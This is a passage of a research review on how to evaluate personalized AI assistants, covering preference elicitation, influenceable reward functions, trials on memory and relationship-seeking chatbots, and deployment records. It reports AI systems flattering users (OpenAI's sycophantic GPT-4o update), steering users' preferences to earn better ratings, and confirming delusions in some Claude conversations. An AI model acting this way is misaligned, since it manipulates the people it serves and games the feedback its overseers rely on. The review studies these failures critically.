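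About 97% of participants arrived at a values card, and 89% felt that the process represented them well. People who began with a slogan were as satisfied as anyone else, which is encouraging. But people can feel well represented by a flattering description, and the study had no comparison group that just wrote down its views. Klingefjord and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect GPT-4's skill at writing stories. The moral graph also combines everybody's values, so it suits a model that serves the public. The interview is more useful for a single user. According to the student's note, she wants to solve problems alone, and a few questions could reveal whether this is because she cares about the exam, her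 confidence or not depending on a machine.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether a reflective conversation helps a model predict one person's judgements. In the main experiment, 21 people watched a simulated agent pick apples near other agents' orchards and decided whether it was behaving respectfully. Each person commented on a few varied examples. GPT-3.5 then listed features of the behaviour the person might be using and suggested others to consider. After the person responded, it showed them the case where its prediction was least certain. The model then used the whole conversation to judge new cases.

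People meant very different things by respect. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others each used seven features. With a reflective dialogue, the model's judgements matched the participants' own 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version that had their comments on examples but no dialogue. (These figures give respectful and disrespectful cases equal weight, so guessing would score 50%.) In a second experiment, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should save, and the figures were 65% and 53%, though that gain is less certain. A small neural network scored 79% in that experiment, but it was trained on 30 of a person's decisions, while the dialogue needed only six examples.

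It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from understanding people better. In interviews, five of the 21 participants said that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider or revise what they meant by respect, and everyone labelled the test cases after the conversation. If GPT-3.5 suggests that a respectful agent picks up litter, and the person starts to judge agents by whether they pick up litter, the model will predict her judgements more accurately. She may have discovered something she cared about all along or just gone along with a suggestion. Blair and colleagues could have distinguished these possibilities better by also collecting labels before the conversation and some weeks later.

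### When the system changes the person who judges it

A personalized assistant may talk to someone for years, so it can influence them more than a fifteen-minute conversation can. Suppose the student's chatbot keeps remarking that nobody does statistics by hand any more. By May she has changed her note to ask for answers, and when a researcher asks about the past year, she gives the chatbot full marks. She has thought about her rating and means it, but the chatbot helped shape the preferences behind it.

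Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They give the person a changeable state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a different reward function R_θ for each value of θ. An action affects both the next situation and the next θ, so its score can depend on which version of the person evaluates it. If no course of action is best according to every version she could become, they call the case normatively ambiguous.

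In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now scores each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing at +100. The table adds up the scores over three evenings, assuming that doing nothing scores 0.

| Who scores the evenings | Conspiracies every evening | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
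| Bob as he is on each evening | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

Asking Bob for a hindsight rating at the end gives the system the strongest incentive to change him. Asking him each evening is only slightly safer, because his objection counts once and his later ratings outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a change is permanent and the changed person is easier to please on average, a system that maximizes ratings as they come in will always make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

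This objection applies only weakly to the shopping experiment. The chatbots changed what people believed about a television, and the outcome corrected that belief, but nothing suggests the chatbots changed what people wanted. The objection is much stronger for tutoring, companionship or politics over many months. Even there, somebody has to measure the change, because an influence that is possible in principle may be small in practice. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm did not significantly affect users' political hostility over periods of up to three months.

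### The earlier self, a break and disclosure

One remedy is to judge the chatbot by what the user wanted earlier. The student wanted to learn in September, so a chatbot that talked her out of it has failed by that standard. But people also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a problem they call lock-in. In their example, Charlie's therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. If the chatbot always follows those preferences, it will keep encouraging the same thoughts, even if he would have come to question them.

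The earlier self can also demand a change that the later self will regret. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates it once he becomes one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would urge him to keep writing for the rest of his life. The student's judgement in September isn't decisive either, but it is still worth recording, because without it a researcher couldn't tell that the student had changed.

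Another option is to ask her after a break from the chatbot. This resembles an objective Carroll and colleagues examine, which scores a system by the preferences the person would have developed without it. In the example of Bob, a break works perfectly because he returns to his old self as soon as the system does nothing. Other changes last, so if the student still wants finished answers after a month away, the chatbot may have permanently persuaded her, or she may have learned something true about her own priorities. If she goes back to wanting hints, the chatbot's influence has probably worn off, but the influence of a good tutor's encouragement might wear off too. Her answers in the first days of a break may also be misleading if she mostly misses the convenience.

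A comparison group that never used the chatbot gives a better idea of how students' wishes would change over a year without it. But the group only shows what happens on average, so we can't tell from it what this particular student would have wanted. People also aren't always better judges when they haven't been influenced, since they often go to a teacher or a therapist in order to change.

The researcher could instead disclose the influence. She might show the student her September and May notes, along with the chatbot's remarks about statistics in between, and ask whether she is content with how her mind changed. Her answer would cover the process as well as the result. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent preferences about being influenced, but they suggest extending it to do so. Blair's participants show that people can sometimes say what changed their minds, but they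 could report only the influences they had noticed. Disclosure also comes too late for someone like Bob, who may well be grateful to the system for opening his eyes. The wording of the disclosure could also sway the student's answer, as with any briefing. It would help to also ask her in September which kinds of influence she would accept.

None of these judges is reliable alone, but they will often agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule based on agreement, under which a system's behaviour is acceptable only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system at all:

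EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ.

Here π is the system's behaviour, π₀ is doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected total score according to the person in state θ. The rule's weakness is that a person's possible selves can disagree so much that only doing nothing passes. The rule would prevent a system from showing Bob conspiracy theories, but it might also rule out a therapist who changes a patient for the better, if the patient would have hated the result before therapy began.

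Telling the student that t is −1.5 and not −0.3 should pass easily, because she would want the correction in September, in May and after a month without the chatbot. A year of finished answers fails if, judged by her preferences in September, having no chatbot would have been better. A year of hints fails if the same is true by her preferences in May. If her September and May judgements conflict, a researcher can report both, or choose one and defend the choice, but collecting more ratings in May won't resolve the conflict.

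## Trials that follow people's choices and well-being over time

A randomized trial can estimate how people would have fared, on average, with a different chatbot, which a student's judgements in September and May can't show about her own year. Researchers give some people a personalized model and others a generic one, and later compare how the groups have fared. Three recent trials did this, over periods from five days to a month. They measured several outcomes that are easy to confuse, but people can follow a model's advice, or feel that it knows them, without being any better off.

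### Following advice and benefiting from it

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes each. The participants, a broadly representative sample of the UK, first picked health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions that helped them settle on a problem to discuss. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, then assigned them at random to nine conditions. Eight of these were the possible combinations of three settings in the model's prompt:

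- a strong or a minimal emphasis on safety
- instructions to give concrete advice or general advice
- access or no access to personal information, namely the participant's demographics, questionnaire scores and answers to the 16 questions

In the ninth condition, participants talked about a hobby or interest.

Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants reported whether they had followed the model's advice. Among those who had discussed a problem, 73.6% of people with a generic model said they had followed it, compared with 77.7% of people with a personalized one. Taken at face value, personalization led about 4 more people in 100 to act on the advice, although the 95% interval is 0.2 to 8. The other two settings made no reliable difference.

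More compliance isn't a benefit in itself, since a chatbot that talked more students into dropping statistics would also increase compliance. Even among participants who described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the model had flattered them more during the conversation. That is only a correlation, but it is a reason to be wary of treating compliance as a sign of good advice. The system blocked replies that a second model flagged as harmful, so the advice may have been safer than usual.

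Luettgau and colleagues measured benefit by combining questionnaires about mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. One point on this score is roughly one standard deviation. The table shows differences in how much the score had changed by the follow-up.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized advice against generic advice | +0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
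| Personalized advice against a hobby chat | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| All advice against a hobby chat | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

In the top two rows, personalization left people better off than generic advice but no better off than a hobby chat about gardening or football. Both results can hold if generic advice left people slightly worse off than the hobby chat. If the hobby group is set at 0, the personalized group is also at about 0 and the generic group is at about −0.05. The average of the personalized and generic groups is −0.025, which matches the bottom row.

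Luettgau and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt 0.09 worse than people who had discussed a hobby, and personal information probably reduced this difference. But the trial doesn't establish that generic advice had a lasting negative effect. The hobby group had about 250 people and the other two had about 1,000 each, so a difference of 0.05 is easier to detect between personalized and generic advice than between either of them and the hobby chat.

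People followed personalized advice more often than generic advice, by 4.1 percentage points, but this can't explain much of its larger gain in well-being. People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. Even if following it caused all of that improvement, the higher rate would add only 0.041 × 0.11, or about 0.005, to average well-being, a tenth of the difference between personalized and generic advice. If the difference is real, it probably came from better advice or from a conversation that felt more relevant.

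There is also reason to doubt that following the advice caused the improvement. The difference in improvement between people who followed suggestions and people who didn't was at least as large when the suggestions were about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to take advice and to feel better a few weeks later.

When Luettgau and colleagues asked people directly whether the advice had made them feel better, the answers were about the same for advice and hobby chats. Personalization again had a small effect, this time among people who followed the advice. They rated it higher than people who didn't follow it, by 0.9 points on a five-point scale when the advice was generic and 1.1 points when it was personalized.

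Well-being returned roughly to its starting level after both kinds of conversation, so neither seems to have had much long-term effect. But the trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so we can't tell how people would have felt without one.

### Feeling known for five days

In a Google DeepMind study of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues had people hold five conversations with a chatbot. They compared chatbots that had either memory or a survey-based persona with a control chatbot that had no personal information. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished all five days.

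Both kinds of personalization made people feel that the chatbot knew them. At the end, participants rated statements such as "The AI assistant seemed to know me well". Compared with the control group, the average rating was 0.67 standard deviations higher in the memory group and 0.79 higher in the survey group. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the survey group scored higher than about 78% of the control group.

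Yet personalization didn't make the chatbot seem significantly more useful or competent over the week, and people felt no closer to it. These ratings all rose from day to day at about the same rate in the personalized and control groups. Without the control group, Akbulut and colleagues could easily have mistaken an effect of familiarity for an effect of personalization.

By one count, participants disclosed about 10% more personal details to the chatbot with memory than to the control chatbot. The overall difference was borderline (p = 0.052 after correction), but disclosures to the chatbot with memory grew faster over the week. These participants didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate, so they may not have noticed that they were sharing more. Neither personalized group reported significantly more regret about having shared information, but this doesn't show whether they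 regretted taking the advice.

After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice than they had been before the study. The survey group showed no such decline for friends and experts. Ratings of the chatbot alone would not have shown this difference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a file of survey answers feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, but this explanation is a guess.

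### What an empty memory reveals about the prompt

After each session, participants also rated the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today" from 1 to 7. On the first day, agreement was 0.39 points lower in the survey group than in the control group. A natural explanation, similar to one Akbulut and colleagues suggest, is that people found it presumptuous when a chatbot they had just started using seemed to know about their lives.

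But agreement was also 0.34 points lower in the memory group, whose chatbot on the first day was a generic model with instructions to personalize but no memories yet. The lower score can't have come from information about the user, so the instructions are the likely cause. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote.

The instructions differed from the control prompt in more than one way. They told the model that it knew so much about the user that very few of its replies should be generic, and asked it to weave in personal details without announcing them. They also told it to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, which the control prompt did not. A model that follows these instructions without any facts might hint at knowledge it doesn't have, or give vaguer advice while trying to sound personal. It might be possible to tell which of these happened by reading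 the transcripts, but not from the ratings. Spohn and colleagues also saw quality fall when they told a model to pretend it knew the user.

If the instructions had the same effect in both groups, the survey itself changed first-day agreement by −0.39 − (−0.34) = −0.05 points. Both estimates have standard errors above 0.1, so this change is indistinguishable from zero.

Every comparison with the control group in this trial therefore combines the effects of the information and the instructions. By the fifth day, the survey group had closed about half of its gap with the control group, but the memory group had not gained significantly, even though only its chatbot was learning more about people each day. Isolating the effect of the information would have required giving the control group the same instructions with no information to apply them to. The memory group was in that situation by accident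 on the first day.

### A month with a model that remembers

Five days may be too short for memory to help. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 UK adults for four weeks. Participants talked to a version of Llama 3.1 about either their emotional lives or UK policy for five to ten minutes every weekday. For half of them, GPT-4o summarized each conversation and the system added the summaries to later prompts. For the other half, the model had no record of earlier days' conversations.

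People noticed the memory. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model, or on their emotional or social health at the end of the month. It did make the model seem slightly more like a friend and less like a tool (by 3 points out of 100), and AI in general seem somewhat more conscious (by 4.5 points).

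The trial was mainly meant to study relationship-seeking, which Kirk and colleagues controlled with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim feelings and talk about itself, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The trial used five strengths of the vector, assigned at random.

Relationship-seeking behavior alone could make a model seem to remember its users. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them. A developer who asks users whether a chatbot knows them may therefore be measuring its conversational style rather than what it remembers.

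In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. The two kinds of model were about equally helpful throughout, with an average difference of 0.2 points (95% interval −1.9 to 2.3). Someone who compared the models for a few minutes, as people did in the PRISM-X experiment, would have seen the relationship-seeking style when its advantage in engagement was largest.

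To measure attachment, participants rated statements each Friday such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This sadness was 6 points higher on average with relationship-seeking models, and it rose over the month, especially in the last week. Participants also became 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. But their feeling that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and fell faster with the relationship-seeking ones.

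This attachment did not come with measurably better health. Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt a little better right after talking to a friendly model, but this effect also faded over the weeks. The friendly models look successful only if they are judged by what people wanted next rather than by how people were doing.

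Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the model less. They put 23% of participants in this group, and estimated that a relationship-seeking model added one such person for every 23 people who used it. These figures are less reliable than the averages because the classification depends on whether each person's ratings rose or fell, however slightly, and because some sadness is natural in the final week of a month of daily conversations.

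A firmer sign of attachment is that 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their AI at the end, which took extra time for no extra pay. People in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once were about half as likely to say goodbye. This difference fits with attachment growing over repeated use, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

### Trials that change more than personalization

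Some longer trials measure outcomes that matter to users but can't show what personalization contributes, because they change several things at once.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the broadest change, taking the AI away, by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the break ended. Participants' emotional state didn't change significantly. Some described asking family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

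These people had been choosing to use ChatGPT every day, so the result is a small warning against inferring benefit from usage. It isn't very certain, though, because the trial had enough participants to reliably detect an effect of about 0.3, and the effect it found was a third of that size. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this difference, but they could adjust only for what they knew about the people who left. And because the break removed the whole assistant, we can't tell whether ChatGPT's memory of its users affected their loneliness.

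Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American students to use Flourish, a well-being app with a personalized chatbot, or to join a waiting list. Over six weeks, the app group reported more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging than the waiting-list group, and their loneliness fell faster. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change significantly. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The authors without such ties ran recruitment and data collection, which reduces the concern about bias. However, students who have just received a well-being app may expect to feel better, unlike those on a waiting list, and this expectation could affect their answers. The app also combines its chatbot with mood check-ins, exercises and rewards, so the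 trial can't isolate the effect of personalization.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial closest to the statistics student's situation. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor largely avoided this harm. The designers had prepared the tutor's hints for each problem, not for each pupil, so the trial tested the kind of help and not how well it fits the person. It does show that performance with an assistant can be a poor measure of learning, because practice scores alone would have made the ordinary chatbot look clearly better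 than no AI.

### Why the trials disagree about advice

Personalization raised advice-following in the UK trial but lowered it on the first day of the Google DeepMind trial. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the conflicting results, because the first-day drop was fairly large (d = −0.35 and −0.41) and appeared in both personalized groups. Several differences between the trials could explain them.

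Luettgau and colleagues asked participants weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut and colleagues asked theirs the same day what they would do. In the UK trial, people who intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had, but intentions and later reports can still differ. For example, advice that takes account of someone's working hours may not sound any better to her that evening, but she will find it easier to carry out. Reports made weeks later also depend on memory, and some people may say they followed the advice because they think the researchers hope they did.

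The models in the two trials also had different information about the user. In the UK trial, that information included answers about the problem the person was about to discuss. In the other trial, the survey covered politics, hobbies, moral values and much else, most of which has little bearing on how to approach a difficult conversation with a sister.

The conversations differed in how much they gave people to act on. UK participants brought a problem of their own, whereas Akbulut and colleagues assigned the topics and on the first day asked people to describe their ideal of a healthy relationship. It isn't obvious how someone would act on advice about an ideal.

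The first-day drop probably reflects the instructions to personalize more than the personal information, as the empty memory suggests. If so, the first-day results provide very little evidence on whether people follow advice more when the model knows them, and the two trials don't disagree on that question. The UK result is better evidence, but the effect is small. A rise from 73.6% to 77.7% corresponds to a d of about 0.12. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of 0.30, so they could easily have missed an increase as small as the one in the UK.

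### Which null results are informative

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that the effect is close to zero or that the trial was too small to detect it. The 95% interval helps tell these apart because it shows how large an effect is still consistent with the data.

| Null result | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized advice, compared with a hobby chat (Luettgau and colleagues) | A lasting average gain of more than 0.06 from one conversation | Gains from repeated use, or over no conversation |
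| Memory and health over four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) | An average effect much above 0.1 standard deviations | Richer memories, or longer use |
| Relationship-seeking and emotional health (Kirk and colleagues) | An average effect above 0.05 standard deviations | Harm to a vulnerable minority |
| Personalization and usefulness over five days (Akbulut and colleagues) | A large gain | A modest gain that builds up |

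The figure for memory is an estimate based on group size. About 1,000 people had a model with memory and about 1,000 had one without. The groups that discussed emotional and political topics were the same size, and the interval for the difference in their emotional health is ±0.05 standard deviations, so the memory comparison should be about as precise.

The null results for memory are also informative because participants clearly noticed that the model remembered them. If they hadn't, the lack of benefit might only mean that the memory system was broken. They still didn't find the model more helpful, and with groups of this size, a gain of more than about 4 points out of 100 seems unlikely.

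The five-day trial does not rule out a worthwhile gain in usefulness from memory. On a five-point scale, ratings in the memory group rose by 0.04 points per session more than in the control group, with a standard error of 0.03. The data are therefore consistent with an extra rise of up to about 0.1 points per session, or 0.4 points between the first day and the fifth. A gain of that size would matter to a developer, and personalization through memory should improve with use.

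Even a precise null result applies only to the kind of personalization that a trial tested. In all three trials, the personalized model had a page or so of text about someone in its prompt, and nobody trained it on the person's own ratings or choices. In the four-week trial, half the participants were debating UK policy, and it is hard to see how a better memory of the user would help with that. By contrast, a tutor that remembers that the statistics student confuses the standard deviation with the standard error can give her a different hint, and we could use her exam to check whether it helped. None of the three trials tested a skill in this way, so their null results are little evidence about whether memory makes a better tutor.

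The lack of an effect on depression or anxiety in the Flourish trial is even less informative. The students weren't a clinical group, so most had little room to improve, and they typically used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week.

An average effect near zero can also hide that a model helped some people and harmed others. To check for this, Luettgau and colleagues counted the people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had crossed a clinical threshold or clearly worsened by the follow-up. These people made up about 6% to 8% of each group, with no sign of a difference between personalized advice, generic advice and a chat about hobbies. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but some people get worse over any few weeks, and a model that harmed one person in a hundred while helping another would produce the same totals.

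## What deployed systems and their records show

A trial of 2,000 people can easily miss a harm that affects one person in a thousand, and its participants often discuss whatever the researchers assign. Records of ordinary use cover far more conversations, with people who have real quarrels, deadlines and illnesses. But these people choose which system to use, what to ask it and when to stop. The records show what happened to them but usually lack a comparison group to show how they would have done with a generic model or none at all.

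### What ChatGPT writes down about people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories that ChatGPT had stored about its users. Eighty regular users requested copies of their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donated them for research. The histories of 65 of them contained 2,050 memories in total.

A search of users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save" found that only 84 memories, or 4%, followed an explicit request. ChatGPT created the other 96% without one. The search would miss unusually worded requests, but it would have to miss a great many to change the result substantially. If the early memory feature responded mostly to strong cues, those cues were rarely explicit requests.

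GPT-4o, which labelled the memories, found psychological information in 52% of them. Desires were by far the most common kind, appearing in 73% of those memories, or about 38% of the total. Such memories could help a model serve its users, but the category combines preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals, from a taste in music to a resolution to change one's life. A memory that our student wants finished answers would go in the same category as a memory that she wants to solve problems alone.

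### Why a faithful record can still mislead

Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. The figure comes from word overlap, the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's messages or in earlier memories. The overlap falls to 47% when a memory is compared only with the message that triggered it. Word overlap with the full history is a lenient test, because a long history contains most common words, and a memory can reuse someone's words while changing their meaning.

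The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. In one weakly supported case, ChatGPT recorded that a user likes Nirvana because the user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", but the user might have been choosing music for someone else's party.

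A memory can mislead even when the user's chats fully support it. Suppose ChatGPT records that our student asks for complete answers to statistics problems. This is accurate, but it describes her habit rather than her goal. She may never mention why she is taking the course, because she can get help with a t-test without explaining that. And if she changes her mind in May, a memory from March will be out of date, even though it was accurate when it was saved.

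The faithfulness check also misses anything important that ChatGPT never saved, because it only tests whether the conversation supports the memories that were saved. Only about 9% of the 22,971 user messages in the study led to a memory. In the controlled tests, memory systems lost corrections, among other things. To find out whether the memories reflect people's goals, a researcher would have to show users their own lists and ask which entries they want the model to act on and what is missing.

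### An update that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

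A new signal can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one even when the primary signal has more weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings count 0.3 times as much as the primary signal, the honest answer scores higher, 0.95 to 0.87. If they count 0.6 times as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10.

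The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Researchers have since tested memory's effect directly by adding and removing profiles. The company called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

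Several of OpenAI's checks missed the model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

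The A/B test is the most instructive of these failures because it had a comparison group, which most records lack. But OpenAI compared the new and old versions on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer test with the same measures might not have helped much, since people can keep liking a flattering model until they find out what it got wrong.

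OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

### What the companies say they want

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the update came out. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' own specifications, cites the episode as an example of the gaps that remain between specifications and behavior. A written standard is therefore weak evidence of what a model does, but it shows what the developer is willing to be judged by.

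In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which it lists in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what people are trying to achieve and helping them pursue it. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of a person's intentions and preferences, which a memory about Nirvana, for example, could distort.

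Anthropic's constitution addresses reliance and engagement more directly. Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to optimize for either, and they ask whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on it. They want people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted person who cares about them, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

Both companies thus reject the idea that a good answer is whatever the user likes at the time, but their emphasis differs. Anthropic's test for reliance is close to the informed-self standard, while OpenAI starts from what the user intends and adds a concern for her ability to choose. The difference matters once the student has changed her note to ask for answers. On OpenAI's approach, her intent favours giving her the answer, though concern for her ability to choose might favour offering to teach her.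 Anthropic's test depends on whether she would endorse the change on reflection, which the model can't tell from the note.

A standard is most useful in difficult cases. The main new criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that many of the spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach the model what to do in such cases.

The companies publish some evidence on whether their models meet these standards. Askell and colleagues promise to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in system cards, the reports released with new models. OpenAI has begun collecting difficult prompts to test whether its models follow each principle in the Spec. It also admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

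Tests like these examine what a model writes in response to chosen prompts. They can show that it flatters people or encourages them to depend on it, but a model could pass them all and still leave our student unable to run a t-test. OpenAI also studied people's well-being in a randomized trial with the MIT Media Lab, but that trial came before the current Spec and didn't test whether a model meets it.

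### Conversations that users rated highly

A study by Anthropic and outside researchers comes closer to checking the company's aims against real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the model's, or lead them to hand over actions and decisions that ought to express their own values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next.

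Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or supply fabricated information, made up 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would produce 76,000 such conversations daily. A trial with a few thousand people could not have measured the rarest kinds. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

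The exact rates are uncertain because the study relies on an LLM judge. More than 95% of the judge's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, being one level off could mean rating a moderate case as severe. Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate could greatly inflate their measured frequency. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 (0.05%) as severe, these errors would account for about two thirds of a measured rate of 0.076%.

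The definitions would probably also miss the harm to our student. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, and help with technical tasks gets the lowest rating. Giving the student finished statistics answers for a term would look harmless on this scale, even though she had written that she wanted to learn.

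Some users said in the conversation that things had gone wrong. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to partners, relatives or former partners, and many regretted it at once, writing things like "it wasn't me". A draft in the user's own style might have felt less foreign, but sending it would have been no wiser. People who had acted on false beliefs mostly went on believing them, so counting expressions of regret would miss many of the worst cases.

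To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 that people had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs, moral judgements or actions | Higher for all three |
| Signs that the user had taken on a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values | Much lower |

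The ratings fell only where the user was likely to have noticed the problem. This fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o and the shopping experiment, where people's ratings dropped once they learned what they had bought. But it doesn't establish that people prefer to be misled. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The same user might also have rated a more careful reply even higher had she seen one.

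Sharma and colleagues could make that comparison for a preference model, or reward model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best answer to each prompt. Its picks were disempowering about as often as Claude's answers overall, so it neither favoured disempowering answers, as the users seemed to, nor selected against them. This part of training doesn't seem to be enough to make models meet the standard on reliance in Anthropic's constitution.

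Disempowerment potential also rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, which may explain the rise, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or people in difficulty may have started to rate more conversations. The records fit all of these explanations, so Sharma and colleagues don't try to choose between them.

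### Companions and lower well-being

The same problem affects research on AI companions. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated chats, totaling 464,687 messages.

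The survey alone would have given a poor idea of what people used the service for. Few chose companionship as their main purpose, but about half described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Companionship, by all three measures, was associated with lower well-being among people who used chatbots with similar intensity.

| How the researchers identified companionship | How common it was | Association with well-being |
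|---|---|---|
| The main purpose people chose | 11.8% of participants | −0.48 |
| People's descriptions of the relationship | 51.0% of participants | −0.32 |
| The content of donated chats | 92.9% of donors had at least one such chat | −0.27 |

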